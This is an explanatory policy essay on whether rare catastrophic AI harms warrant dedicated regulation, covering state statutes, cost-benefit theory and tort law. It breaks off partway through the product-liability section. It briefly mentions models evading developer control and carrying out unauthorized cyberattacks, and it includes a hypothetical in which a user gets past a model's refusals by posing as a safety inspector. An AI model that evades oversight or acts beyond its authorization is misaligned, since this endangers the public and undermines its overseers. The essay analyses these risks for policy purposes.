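# Do rare but catastrophic AI harms justify regulation beyond existing law?

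## The question, the three harms and the two kinds of law

The regulation of catastrophic AI risk concerns harms that artificial intelligence is unlikely to cause in any one year but that would be very severe if they happened. Most lawmaking on AI deals with more ordinary harms, such as a biased hiring tool or a fake nude photograph. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) counts over 1,200 AI bills introduced by American state legislators in 2025 and almost 150 enacted, and the press tends to call all of it "AI legislation". The narrower question is whether existing laws can deal with the rare catastrophic harms, or whether the companies that build the most capable AI models need separate rules that require them to plan ahead, and someone to enforce those rules.

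California's statute on catastrophic AI risk took effect in January 2026, and similar statutes in New York and Illinois take effect on January 1, 2027. Congress has passed nothing comparable. Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, noted in November 2026 that several bipartisan proposals for mandatory audits and incident reports had yet to become law, and that the likelihood and timing of the worst risks remained uncertain. For now the federal approach relies on a voluntary accord that the heads of the large AI companies signed with President Trump in September (AP, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms*, 2026).

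### Three harms

Three examples come up again and again in this debate, and they have less in common than the word "catastrophic" suggests.

One of the three harms is AI help with a biological weapon. Someone who wants to spread a disease but lacks the training asks a general-purpose AI model, and the model supplies steps that this person could not have worked out from textbooks and search engines. Specialists use the term "uplift" for how much better people do at a harmful task with the model than with the tools they already had. The person who acts is malicious, the company behind the model is a supplier, quite possibly an unwitting one, and the victims are strangers to both. The deaths cannot be undone, and because infections incubate, a release could go unnoticed for days or weeks, by which time the disease may be spreading by itself.

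Synthetic media in an election work differently. They are images, audio and video that AI makes or alters, including deepfakes of real people. For example, a fake recording of a candidate admitting to taking bribes might circulate two days before the vote. A rival campaign, a foreign intelligence service or a teenager could have made it. It harms the candidate and the voters, including those who never heard it but must live with the result. Journalists may expose the fake within hours, but its effect is much harder to establish because nobody can observe how the same people would have voted without it. A court can punish the forger afterwards, but it can't easily undo the effect on the election.

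An undetected failure in a safety-critical system can do harm that nobody intended. Lives depend on these systems, which include software that sets drug doses or balances a power grid. A hospital might install an AI dosing system that handles most patients well but underdoses one uncommon group. Doctors would see slightly more deaths than they expected among people who were already very ill. This could go on for years, in every hospital that bought the product, before anyone compared the figures. Once someone noticed, the vendor could correct the fault and stop further harm, but could not undo the deaths.

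These differences affect what law can achieve. The threat of a lawsuit deters a vendor that wants to stay in business. It does very little to deter a person planning mass murder, who already faces the heaviest sentence the state can impose. Any further legal pressure therefore has to apply to the developer of the model. A lawsuit also needs a plaintiff who knows about the harm, and the families of the underdosed patients may not know. It is also hard to say how much money would compensate an electorate.

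### How legislators have defined catastrophe

California's legislature wrote the definition that others have since copied. In Senate Bill 53, enacted in September 2025 and available in full in an online archive of AI laws as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must arise from a single incident, and in that incident the model must do one of three things:

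- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out, without meaningful human supervision, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

Some risks do not count even at that size. The main exclusion is for information that anyone could find in much the same form from a source other than an AI model. This turns the idea of uplift into a legal test. The legislature also excluded lawful activity of the federal government, and harm from a frontier model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

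A frontier model is a general-purpose model whose training, including any later fine-tuning, took more than 10^26 computing operations. A frontier developer is whoever trains one. The heavier duties, chiefly to publish a safety plan and follow it, fall on large frontier developers, those with over $500 million in annual revenue. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* puts their number at roughly five to eight companies. That number may grow. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, analysts expect the number of models above the computing threshold to rise from a handful to about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030.

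New York's legislators adopted the same casualty and damage figures and the same three causes (New York State Senate, 2026), and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the Illinois version as virtually identical. The draft federal bill that the AI company Anthropic has circulated in Congress also makes 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage a condition for blocking a model. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) adds that no incident the leading laboratories have disclosed has come near widespread deaths or damage on that scale.

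The threshold is a drafting choice, despite the wide agreement on it. An earlier version of the California bill set it at more than 100 people, according to a committee analysis from the California State Assembly. The 51st casualty does not make a harm different in kind, but a legislature has to set the line somewhere.

Which of the three standard harms qualify depends more on the list of causes than on the numbers. Help with a biological weapon is clearly covered, but election manipulation is not, because a stolen election does not in itself kill people or damage property. Even if a deepfake set off riots in which 60 people died, it would not qualify unless the model had also done one of the three listed things.

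The safety-critical failure fits the text badly too, on a plain reading. A system that gives wrong doses unnoticed has not attacked a computer or escaped anyone's control. If a human had made the same mistake, the likely charge would be negligence or at worst manslaughter, and neither is on the list. Deaths spread over years and many hospitals are also hard to describe as a single incident, and the software may well be too small to be a frontier model.

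European rule-makers drew the boundary differently. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models requires providers that follow it to always assess four risks, which CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, lists as weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, offensive cyber capability and harmful manipulation. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) points out that the wider set of risks to consider includes major accidents, threats to critical sectors and harm to democratic processes. That wider set covers all three standard harms. In general discussion, too, people often use "catastrophic" for anything on a national scale, including elections, so it helps to check which sense a writer means.

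### Existing law and a dedicated regime

In this debate, "existing law" means law that applies to AI but was not written for it. It includes liability for injuries, consumer protection, criminal law and safety rules for particular sectors such as medicine and aviation. A dedicated regime, such as the California statute, is a set of rules written specifically for AI developers or AI systems, with its own duties and enforcement.

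The two kinds of law differ in when they apply, and driving is subject to both. Before-the-fact rules require you to pass a test and get a license before you drive, and in many places to have a mechanic inspect your car's brakes every year or two. These rules bind even people who have never hurt anyone. If you then carelessly hit a cyclist, after-the-fact liability lets the cyclist sue, and you or your insurer must pay.

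The distinction between existing law and dedicated AI rules is separate from the distinction between acting before a harm and acting after it. In the United States, existing law requires a drug company to get Food and Drug Administration approval before selling a new medicine. A legislature could also write a dedicated AI statute that contained only a right to sue after a harm. Many proposals combine measures that act before a harm with measures that act after it. The 2023 paper *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, for example, proposes liability for foreseeable harms together with model testing and safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

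Governments know how many people die on the roads each year, and insurers can price the risk of a bad driver. No one has comparable figures for AI-assisted pandemics, which could also kill far more people than even a terrible road crash.

### The case that existing law is enough

*AI Regulation and the Case for a Federal Moratorium*, from the International Center for Law & Economics, a think tank, takes this position. Its central claim is that most supposedly new AI harms are familiar legal problems involving new technology. Fraud is illegal whether or not the fraudster used a chatbot, and a developer whose product injures people already faces negligence and product liability claims. The same reasoning extends to the three standard harms. Releasing a pathogen to kill people is murder no matter who explained the method, and the maker of faulty medical software can already expect to be sued.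 On this view, if offenders go unpunished, the remedy is better enforcement of existing law.

The other half of the argument is about cost. AI is a loose collection of methods, so rules aimed at "AI" tend to be poorly targeted. In separate regulatory comments, the International Center for Law & Economics warns that such rules can forbid useful things and overlook harmful ones. Compliance costs are largely fixed, so they burden small firms most. Society is certain to pay them every year for protection against an event that will probably not happen.

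Stout (2026), in *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer*, offers a more targeted version. Stout writes that AI is risky, as are electricity, aviation and teenage drivers. What matters is the source of the risk, which in the frightening scenarios is particular capabilities and the people who get access to them. This suggests checking who uses the most sensitive capabilities, somewhat as banks check their customers' identities, rather than imposing general oversight on whole models. Stout also worries that heavy oversight would slow the spread of defensive AI tools, on which security will depend.

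Even its proponents don't claim that this argument fully covers the worst cases. Stout accepts that there are real risks to manage. The moratorium paper opposes a patchwork of state laws but leaves problems on an existential scale to Congress. Its argument is about which legislature should act, and it is compatible with a dedicated federal regime.

### The case for dedicated rules

The early argument on the other side came from *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), which had 24 authors from universities, think tanks and AI companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. They conceded that the models of 2023 did not yet seem to have capabilities that posed severe risks to public safety, but they argued for acting anyway, for three reasons.

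The first was unexpected capabilities. A model's overall performance improves fairly smoothly as its developer adds data and computing power, but particular skills can appear suddenly (other researchers dispute this finding). Nobody can test for every possible skill, and users also find new abilities after release, sometimes just by asking the model to reason step by step.

The second harm is misuse after deployment. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but determined users find ways around the refusals. Developers often can't tell which requests are harmful, because a model uses the same writing skill for an office newsletter and a propaganda campaign.

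The third harm was proliferation. In February 2023 Meta offered a language model called LLaMA only to approved researchers. Within a week, users had posted its weights (the numbers that make up the model) on several websites, and no regulator could then recall them.

For these reasons, Anderljung and colleagues concluded that existing sector rules would leave some of the gravest risks uncovered. Those rules bind known users in known places, such as hospitals and power plants, but a general-purpose model with a dangerous skill is available to everybody, including criminals. The researchers proposed safety standards, reporting duties that would let regulators see what developers were doing, and a supervisor or licensing system to ensure compliance. They also suggested 10^26 operations as an initial threshold for deciding which models to watch, a figure the states later wrote into law.

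Part of their evidence on chemical weapons was visibly weak even at the time, because it came from a specialized drug-discovery program that had proposed over 40,000 toxic molecules, and their definition of frontier AI excludes specialized programs. But their worry about control has held up rather well. AP reported in December 2026 that frontier models had carried out unauthorized cyberattacks.

Later writers put more weight on the limits of lawsuits. Liability deters only if the people who create a risk expect to pay for it, and *Certified Safe* (2024) argues that AI's possible harms are too unpredictable for them to expect this. *Generative AI as Digital Media* (2025) collects related arguments from legal scholars that victims may not notice the harm, that courts may struggle to quantify it, and that a rule set in advance can prevent harm that a court could only compensate. After a catastrophe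 even compensation is doubtful, because the dead cannot receive it and the company responsible may not have the money. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) goes further and applies the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's anti-catastrophe principle to AI. Under this principle, a bad enough worst case justifies regulation even without conclusive evidence that it will occur.

If harms are too hard to foresee for liability to deter them, regulators may also struggle to foresee them. Supporters of dedicated rules do not always address this problem. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) presses the point and concludes that prevention alone is insufficient, since some harms emerge only once a system is in use. The objection seems strong against detailed technical requirements. It is much weaker against duties to test, monitor and report, which are meant to uncover harms nobody has foreseen.

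### What kinds of evidence there are

Each kind of evidence on this dispute leaves a different gap. Economists can work out the conditions under which advance rules beat lawsuits, but theory alone doesn't establish whether AI meets them. Lawyers can identify whom a victim could sue without knowing whether the prospect of a suit would have changed anyone's behavior. Forecasters can estimate the probability of a disaster, but hardly anyone has a track record on events of this type. An experiment can measure how much one model helps people with one laboratory task, and the model is usually out of date by the time the results appear. Records of systems in use are good on frequent failures, poor on rare ones, and omit those nobody detected. Case reports are evidence that something can happen, but not of how often it does. The dedicated statutes are too new to have much of a record.

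Waiting would not help much either. A decade without a catastrophe has a probability of about 90% if the yearly chance of one is 1 in 100, and about 99% if it is 1 in 1,000. Ten quiet years would therefore barely distinguish the two risks, although the expected loss (the probability of the harm multiplied by its size) is ten times larger at 1 in 100, and so is the amount worth spending on prevention.

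This is why people argue about the standard of proof as well as about the facts. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) warn that governments will systematically neglect some risks if they demand very strong evidence before regulating. They note that the tobacco industry in the 1960s and the fossil fuel industry in the 1980s used calls for better evidence to delay regulation. These examples are somewhat convenient, because both alarms proved right, and officials at the time could not have known which alarms would. But the paper's main recommendation, that the first AI rules should make developers and governments look for evidence of risk, does not depend on these examples. Someone who doubts that the risks are large could accept it too, provided the search costs little.

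## Theory: when an unlikely disaster warrants rules in advance

Whether a rule against an unlikely disaster is worth its price depends, in the simplest account, on expected loss. Suppose a disaster has probability p in any one year and would cost L. The expected loss is then p × L a year. A regime that removes a share r of the risk saves r × p × L a year on average, so if it costs C a year, it pays for itself when r × p × L exceeds C. Solving for p gives the break-even probability:

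p* = C / (r × L)

Suppose the regime costs $1 billion a year, the disaster would cost $1 trillion, and the regime removes 10% of the risk. Then p* is $1 billion divided by $100 billion, or 1% a year. The regime is worth having if the true yearly chance of disaster is above 1%; otherwise the money would do more good elsewhere. C includes the benefits lost when the rules delay useful products, as well as the cost of auditors and lawyers. If these bring C to $10 billion a year, p* rises to 10%.

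The shakiest input is r, because nobody has measured how much of the risk an AI statute removes. With C at $1 billion and L at $1 trillion, p* moves a long way as r changes:

| Share of the risk removed (r) | Break-even probability per year (p*) |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 1% |
| 1% | 10% |
| 0.1% | 100% |

Uncertainty about r matters less than the table suggests, because the expected benefit depends only on r's average. Someone who thinks the regime is equally likely to remove 20% of the risk or none of it should use 10%, which leaves p* at 1%. p* is higher if the regime might backfire, for instance by slowing down defensive tools, as Stout worries. If the regime is equally likely to remove 20% of the risk or add 10% to it, the average is 5% and p* doubles to 2%.

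The calculation is fairly easy for ordinary pandemics. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, use an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion and note that pandemics this bad have come about once a century. Cutting the yearly chance from 1% to 0.8% would therefore justify spending up to $32 billion a year. There is no such record for AI disasters, and for election manipulation there is no estimate of the loss, L, either.

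The formula also implies that, to justify its cost, an expensive regime must prevent harms far above the legal threshold for a catastrophe. California's definition starts at $1 billion in damage. A regime that costs $1 billion a year would break even on harms of that size only if one would otherwise happen every year and the regime prevented them all.

### Fat tails and the dismal theorem

So far L has been a single number, but disasters vary in size. For example, a $1 billion loss might have a 10% chance each year, with every tenfold increase in size making a loss ten times less likely: 1% for $10 billion, 0.1% for $100 billion and 0.01% for $1 trillion. Each of the four sizes adds $100 million to the expected annual loss, so the three largest make up three-quarters of it. Yet there is about a nine in ten chance that a decade's records contain none of those three, in which case an analyst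 who averaged the records would miss most of the expected loss. The total also depends on where the list stops, because each further tenfold step, starting with a $10 trillion loss, would add another $100 million.

Losses like these have a fat tail, meaning extreme events are likely enough to dominate the average. Human height, by contrast, has a thin tail. No one is ten times as tall as the average adult, so a few hundred measurements give a reliable mean.

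The Harvard economist Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, showed that a fat tail can come from ignorance alone. Suppose damages follow a thin-tailed bell curve, but its width has to be estimated from limited data. The curve might be wider than the data suggest, and a forecaster who allows for this ends up with a fat-tailed distribution. Weitzman then added the standard assumption that an extra dollar is worth more to people the poorer they are, without limit as their consumption approaches zero. As disasters get worse, the value of an extra dollar grows faster than their probability shrinks, so its expected value is infinite. Taken literally, this "dismal theorem" means that society should give up almost anything today for a little more security in the worst case.

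One objection is that losses have a ceiling, since there is only one world economy to lose. Weitzman agreed and put a ceiling into his model, but the answer then depends on where the ceiling is. In his example, a society that faces a 0.5% chance of a life-ending catastrophe and values its survival at 1,000 times its yearly consumption would pay about 83% of its consumption to avoid the danger. With a multiple of 100, which is roughly the standard figure for an individual life, the same formula gives 33%. Nobody can observe which multiple is right for a civilization.

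In *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, Nordhaus (2009) granted that Weitzman had made an important point about the choice of distributions, but concluded that the theorem holds only under limited conditions, which many uncertain situations do not meet. Weitzman himself made an exception for cases where prior knowledge limits the total damage. In a later restatement, he said he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to the technicalities (Weitzman 2011).

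The exception matters for AI because it applies to some of the standard examples of harm and not others. A faulty dosing system can hurt only the patients of hospitals that use it, so an ordinary average of the possible losses, with a sensible cap, is enough to assess the risk. For an engineered pandemic, the only natural limit on the number of victims is the world's population.

Weitzman included pandemics and "runaway computer systems" on a short list of possible nightmares comparable to climate change. He found climate change the most worrying, though he admitted this was perhaps little more than raw intuition. But he could point to 22 published studies of how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide. On average, they implied about a 5% chance that doubling carbon dioxide would cause more than 7°C of warming. Researchers have no comparable estimates for AI. Under his theorem, knowing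 less makes the tail fatter, but that would be true of any poorly understood danger, and Weitzman wanted people to judge each case on its merits.

### Precaution and its own dangers

Weitzman described his theorem as a generalized precautionary principle. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, though a critic of precaution, arrived at a similar idea without the mathematics, which he called the anti-catastrophe principle. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* applies that principle to AI.

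Under the strong form of the precautionary principle, governments should block any activity that might cause serious harm until someone shows that it is safe. Sunstein objects that blocking a technology can cause serious harm too, so the principle rules out both the technology and the ban. People usually miss this because they look at only one of the dangers. A government that halted the training of more capable AI models, for example, might prevent a disaster, but it might also delay a vaccine that would have stopped the next pandemic.

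His anti-catastrophe principle is narrower and applies only when the worst outcome is catastrophic and nobody can responsibly put a probability on it. A government should then compare the worst case under each option and lean toward the option whose worst case is least bad, while still counting the cost of the precaution and any new risks it brings.

This helps only if the options have clearly different worst cases. Weitzman faced the same difficulty in comparing the fat tail of global warming with the fat tails of proposed remedies such as nuclear power and geoengineering. Halting AI development is a similar case, since people can describe a catastrophe that might follow from either halting or continuing. But the principle fairly clearly supports requiring developers to test their models, because the worst a testing rule can plausibly do is waste money and slow some products.

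### Could a tiny probability justify anything?

An argument that gets stronger as the imagined disaster gets bigger is somewhat suspicious. If L is $1 quadrillion instead of $1 trillion, p* in the first example falls from 1% to 0.001%, and supporters of the regime can always imagine a larger L. Philosophers call the extreme case Pascal's mugging. A stranger promises you an astronomical reward for your wallet, and however little you believe him, he can raise the promise until handing over the wallet has a higher expected value than keeping it.

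One reply is that a democratic government should not use an unlimited L. Shulman and Thornley criticize a common argument for preventing extinction, which counts the enormous number of people who might live in the future. They say this argument justifies too much, including cutting pensions and medical care to build underground refuges for tiny reductions in risk. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis avoids this because it starts from what living people would pay to reduce their own risk of death, which is limited by their incomes. Some philosophers find this limit too low because they think the end of humanity would be worse than the sum of the deaths. Still, American agencies already use this kind of cost-benefit analysis for road safety.

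Another reply is that the less anyone understands a disaster, the less reason there is to think that a particular rule would prevent it rather than make it more likely. When an outlandish story involves a huge L, r is usually close to zero, or it is unclear whether r is positive or negative.

Weitzman thought it arbitrary to ignore every probability below some cutoff, because in a fat-tailed problem this may exclude the outcomes that matter most. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues only that the larger the possible disaster, the lower the probability at which people should take it seriously. It criticizes an editorial in *Nature*, among others, for dismissing existential risk from AI in favor of present harms when people can care about both. Taking a risk seriously is less burdensome than regulating it, so the probability needed to justify an inquiry can reasonably be much lower than the probability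 needed to justify requiring a license.

The objection is strongest when the probability is something like one in a billion. Much of the argument about AI concerns probabilities closer to one in a hundred or one in a thousand over some years, and people insure their houses against risks of about that size.

### Lawsuits or rules: Shavell's four conditions

A regulator may not need to order a precaution that is worth its cost, because the prospect of paying damages might be enough to make the company take it. Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, identified four conditions that decide whether liability or regulation works better: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run. Shavell was writing about accidents in general, but the conditions also apply to a frontier AI developer.

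Liability leaves the choice of precautions to the company, which makes sense if the company understands the danger better than the government does. A frontier developer knows its own model, training data and test results far better than any agency. But it probably knows less than the government about which steps in making a pathogen are difficult, or which groups are trying to make one. The developer's knowledge therefore favors liability for ordinary product faults, but the case is less clear for weapons. The government's limited knowledge of the models is also a reason to make developers report what they know.

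Ability to pay favors regulation. A company can lose no more than it owns, and the worst harms could be far larger than that.

The likelihood of a suit does too. After an AI-assisted attack, investigators might never learn which model the attacker used, if any, and the developer would blame the attacker. Unlike the families of the underdosed patients, the candidate in a deepfake case knows about the harm but may never find the forger.

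Liability is slightly cheaper to administer than regulation. Courts cost money mostly after someone gets hurt, while inspectors must be paid every year, even for a disaster that may never happen. But California's heavier duties apply to only a handful of companies, so supervising them needn't be very expensive.

On balance, Shavell's conditions favor some regulation of a frontier developer in addition to liability, not in place of it. The case is clearest for harms too large to pay for or too hard to trace. In *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, Shavell (1984) found that neither tool alone reduces risk by the right amount, because regulators lack perfect information and the threat of liability weakens when injurers may escape suit or be unable to pay. Using both is generally better. A rule can set a minimum level of care for companies that the threat of lawsuits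 wouldn't influence, and liability gives other companies a reason to exceed it.

### The judgment-proof developer

The harm a developer causes can far exceed what it can pay. For example, a developer worth $50 billion might have a model with a 0.1% chance each year of causing $1 trillion in harm. A precaution costing $200 million a year would halve that chance.

The precaution would reduce society's expected loss from $1 billion a year to $500 million. That $500 million saving exceeds the precaution's $200 million cost, so the company should take it.

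If the disaster happens, the company loses only the $50 billion it has, not the full $1 trillion. Economists call such a company judgment-proof. Its expected loss is $50 million a year, and the precaution reduces this to $25 million. A company that looks only at its finances won't spend $200 million to save $25 million. Lost customers and a ruined reputation don't change this, because the $50 billion already includes everything the company could lose.

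With the same numbers, a company worth more than $400 billion would take the precaution voluntarily if victims always sued and always won. Alphabet and Microsoft are worth far more than that. But if victims succeed less than 40% of the time, the precaution saves even the richest company less than $200 million a year, so no company would take it voluntarily. The usual proposals for fixing liability in such cases are punitive damages and compulsory insurance.

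The example assumes that someone knows about the $200 million precaution and that it works. A regulator who required the wrong precaution would impose the cost and get none of the benefit. The people who run AI companies may care about more than money and take the precaution because they don't want to be responsible for a catastrophe, although a legislature can hardly count on that from every company.

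### What economists have worked out for AI

Several economists have tried to estimate how much precaution AI warrants. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Jones (2025) starts from Covid-19, when Americans in effect gave up nearly 4% of GDP in the face of a mortality risk of about 0.3%. American agencies value a life at about $10 million when setting safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head.

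The best budget then depends on how much spending reduces the risk. Jones's baseline assumes a 1% chance that AI kills everyone over ten years. It also assumes that spending can remove at most half of this risk, and that spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The best level of spending is then 15.8% of GDP a year, even with no weight on future generations. Because the inputs are uncertain, Jones also drew them at random 10 million times. The best level averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in 65% of the runs. It was zero in 33%, mostly because the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it. Jones told Stanford's business school that the right number is "way bigger than anything we're spending now" (Stanford GSB, 2026).

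*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reaches a similarly cautious conclusion by considering AI's potential benefits. Even if AI raised economic growth to 30% a year, a planner who cared about everyone's welfare would go ahead only if the immediate risk of extinction was below 0.28%.

These results are about extinction, a far larger harm than the 50 casualties in the state laws. Jones's results are also about spending, so a government could follow his advice entirely through research grants, without regulating anyone.

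Shulman and Thornley consider a wider class of disasters, those that would kill at least 5 billion people, and apply the cost-benefit methods of an ordinary government agency. They propose American measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters, at a cost of less than $400 billion over ten years, and assume that these would cut the chance of such a disaster during the decade by 0.1 percentage points. They value each life at $7 million, the lowest figure the Department of Transportation uses, and discount steeply for the delay, which gives a benefit to Americans of $646 billion. The measures would still break even if they cut the risk by only about 0.06 percentage points. However, Shulman and Thornley support the 0.1-point assumption with little more than a judgment that it is a low bar. At most $10 billion of the package is for AI, all of it for safety and governance research. So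 the paper is good evidence that preventing catastrophes can pass an ordinary cost-benefit test, but it gives rather weak support for a licensing system.

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) comes closest to a theory of regulation. In its model, every sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that grows faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses, and some sectors would then be unable to switch back. As years pass without a disaster, people become more confident that none is coming. The best policy is therefore to adopt the technology slowly at first, starting where the potential damage is smallest, and to speed up later.

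The pace of adoption depends on the model's inputs. Acemoglu and Lensman assume a 20% chance that a disaster is coming at all, an average wait of 20 years if it is, and even odds that a sector cannot switch back to the old technology. Full adoption then takes about 40 years. It takes almost 60 if the new technology grows at 3.8% a year instead of 2.6%, because in the model a more capable technology also does more damage when people misuse it, and a short delay gives up little compared with a long and prosperous future.

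Without regulation, companies adopt new technology too fast because they bear only part of the damage. A tax that varied by sector would correct this, but the government would need to know a lot about each sector. A uniform tax slows adoption everywhere but doesn't necessarily change which sectors adopt first. Where the most dangerous uses are also the most profitable, Acemoglu and Lensman suggest keeping the technology out of the riskiest sectors until it has proved reasonably safe. This proposal is closer to sector regulation than to a statute about frontier models, which are available to every sector at once.

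The model assumes that society learns at the same speed however widely it uses the technology. If people learn about the dangers mainly through use, some early adoption is valuable as an experiment. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge this and add that faster adoption could be right if regulation can prevent misuse.

### The value of waiting

There can also be good reason to wait before making rules. A law passed early, when legislators know little, may be wrong and stay wrong for a long time. *The negative feedback loop that could “doom” AI*, a newsletter article, gives the example of the National Environmental Policy Act, the American environmental review law that took effect in 1970. According to the article, it was obvious almost from the start that the law would slow the economy, yet Congress made little effort to improve it for decades.

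Waiting for evidence can be valuable. In the first example, suppose the yearly chance of disaster is equally likely to be 2% or zero, and evidence arriving in two years will settle which. The average chance is 1%, so the $1 billion regime breaks even today. If the legislature enacts it now and cannot repeal it for 20 years, the expected net gain is zero. If the legislature waits and enacts the regime only if the chance turns out to be 2%, it has an even chance of gaining $1 billion a year for 18 years, an expected net gain of $9 billion before discounting.

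But a legislature that acts now and can repeal the law after two years also expects to gain $9 billion. Waiting is valuable here because the law is hard to undo. A legislature can therefore answer much of the objection by writing a law that expires unless renewed.

The example also assumes that the evidence arrives with or without a law. Years without a disaster provide little evidence. With Acemoglu and Lensman's numbers, ten such years lower the chance that a disaster is coming only from 20% to about 13%. If companies hold most of the useful evidence, waiting for it is self-defeating without the evidence-seeking rules that Casper and colleagues recommend.

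The consequences of regulating too little can be even harder to reverse than those of regulating too much. Weitzman described the same dilemma for the climate, where greenhouse gases stay in the air for a very long time, but money spent on unnecessary clean technology can't be recovered either. For AI, a legislature can amend a bad statute, however slowly, but no one can recall published model weights or a pathogen that has begun to spread. This favors acting early when the harm would be irreversible and the rule could be changed later.

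How strongly theory supports rules in advance depends on the probability of disaster. In Jones's model, the best level of spending falls from 15.8% of GDP to zero when the risk over the decade falls from 1% to 0.1%. Theory cannot supply these probabilities. Jones drew his from a range of zero to 2% that he chose himself. Acemoglu and Lensman took the median answer from a survey of AI experts, about 10% for existential risk, and doubled it to allow for lesser misuses. Shulman and Thornley relied mainly on other people's published estimates.

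## Legal analysis: what existing law reaches and where it stops

In the earlier example, the threat of lawsuits could persuade even the richest developer to take the $200 million precaution only if victims won at least 40% of the time. Lawyers have few decided cases about general-purpose AI models to help them judge whether victims would win that often, so they reason mostly by analogy with guns, explosives and social media.

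Four general bodies of law apply to an American developer today:

| Body of law | What the claimant or prosecutor must prove | Who can act | Before any harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Lack of reasonable care, which caused a foreseeable injury | Injured people and their families | Rarely; a court may forbid an imminent harm |
| Product liability | A defect in a product, which caused an injury | Injured people and their families | Rarely |
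| Consumer protection | An unfair or deceptive business practice | Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state attorneys general | Yes |
| Criminal complicity | Knowledge of the crime and intent to help | Prosecutors | Only if a crime is already under way |

### Negligence: one attack, step by step

Existing law reaches furthest through negligence. American tort law, which lets injured people sue for compensation, imposes a general duty to take reasonable care not to injure others or damage their property. The duty doesn't depend on a contract, so a developer owes it to strangers as well as customers. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) concludes that frontier developers already have considerable exposure to lawsuits, but that regulation would probably be the better choice if only one of regulation and tort liability were available.

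Suppose a man with no scientific training spends six weeks asking a commercial model how to make a nerve agent. The model refuses until he poses as a safety inspector. He releases the agent in a railway station and kills 300 people. The developer's own testers had got past the refusals the same way before the launch, and the company had postponed a better filter to meet its launch date. The widow of one victim sues.

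She would probably establish a duty of care, because the developer owes one to anybody its activities foreseeably put at risk.

Breach, the failure to take reasonable care, is the strongest part of her claim because of the test results and the postponed filter. The developer could reply that its competitors' filters were no better, but this is not a complete defense. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) cites a 1932 case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Most tugs had none, but a receiver cost little compared with the lost cargo, and the court found a breach. A court that compared costs this way would find the developer in the earlier example careless, since it declined to spend $200 million to avoid $500 million of expected harm. If the developer had tested thoroughly and nobody had found the trick, it would probably win at this step, because negligence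 doesn't cover harm that reasonable care would not have prevented.

Causation is harder to prove. The widow has to show that the attack would not have happened without the developer's carelessness, and the man might have found the recipe in a library or got it from another company's model. Suppose attackers like him succeed 10% of the time without the model and 15% of the time with it. About ten of every 15 who succeed with the model would have succeeded without it, so the chance that it made the difference in any one case is about a third. A civil court requires a chance above one half, so statistics alone would be enough only if the model more than doubled an attacker's chances. Evidence about this particular man could settle the matter, especially his chat logs, if the company kept them and the police know which company to ask.

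Foreseeability matters because a criminal used the developer's AI to cause the deaths. Courts used to treat a deliberate crime as breaking the chain of causation, but the modern trend is to excuse the developer only if the misuse was unforeseeable. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that AI companies have weakened their own position by warning publicly about such misuse. But courts apply the concept of foreseeability flexibly. Some have shielded gun manufacturers from liability for plainly foreseeable shootings, partly because they thought such suits would be bad for society or hard to administer, while others have let the suits proceed. The widow's chances could therefore depend on which state she sues in.

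If she had a 70% chance at each of these four steps, and the chances were independent, she would win only 24% of the time. She would need about 80% at each step to reach the 40% that the precaution requires. These figures are illustrative, and most cases settle before judgment, so a developer may pay something even on a doubtful claim. But a claim that is likely to succeed at each step can still deter too little.

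The claim is simpler when no criminal is involved. Van der Merwe and colleagues imagine researchers who prompt a model to write a computer worm as a test. The worm escapes through a flaw in the company's containment and damages millions of machines. The company controlled the whole experiment, so it can't blame anybody else.

A court could also make the widow's case easier by not requiring her to prove that the defendant was careless. American law imposes this strict liability for "abnormally dangerous" activities, such as storing explosives in a town. Training frontier models might qualify, since only a few firms do it and the risks could be unusually large. But judges rarely recognize new activities as abnormally dangerous, and they usually decline to apply the rule to something the defendant has already sold or released. Strict liability is therefore more likely to help in the case of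 the escaped worm than in that of the railway station.

### Is a model a product?

Product liability is the other route to a stricter standard, but only if the court accepts that a model is a product. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, the most common view in 2024 was that software is not a product unless it comes inside a physical one. Faulty dosing software in a hospital's infusion pump would count, but a chatbot on a website probably wouldn't.

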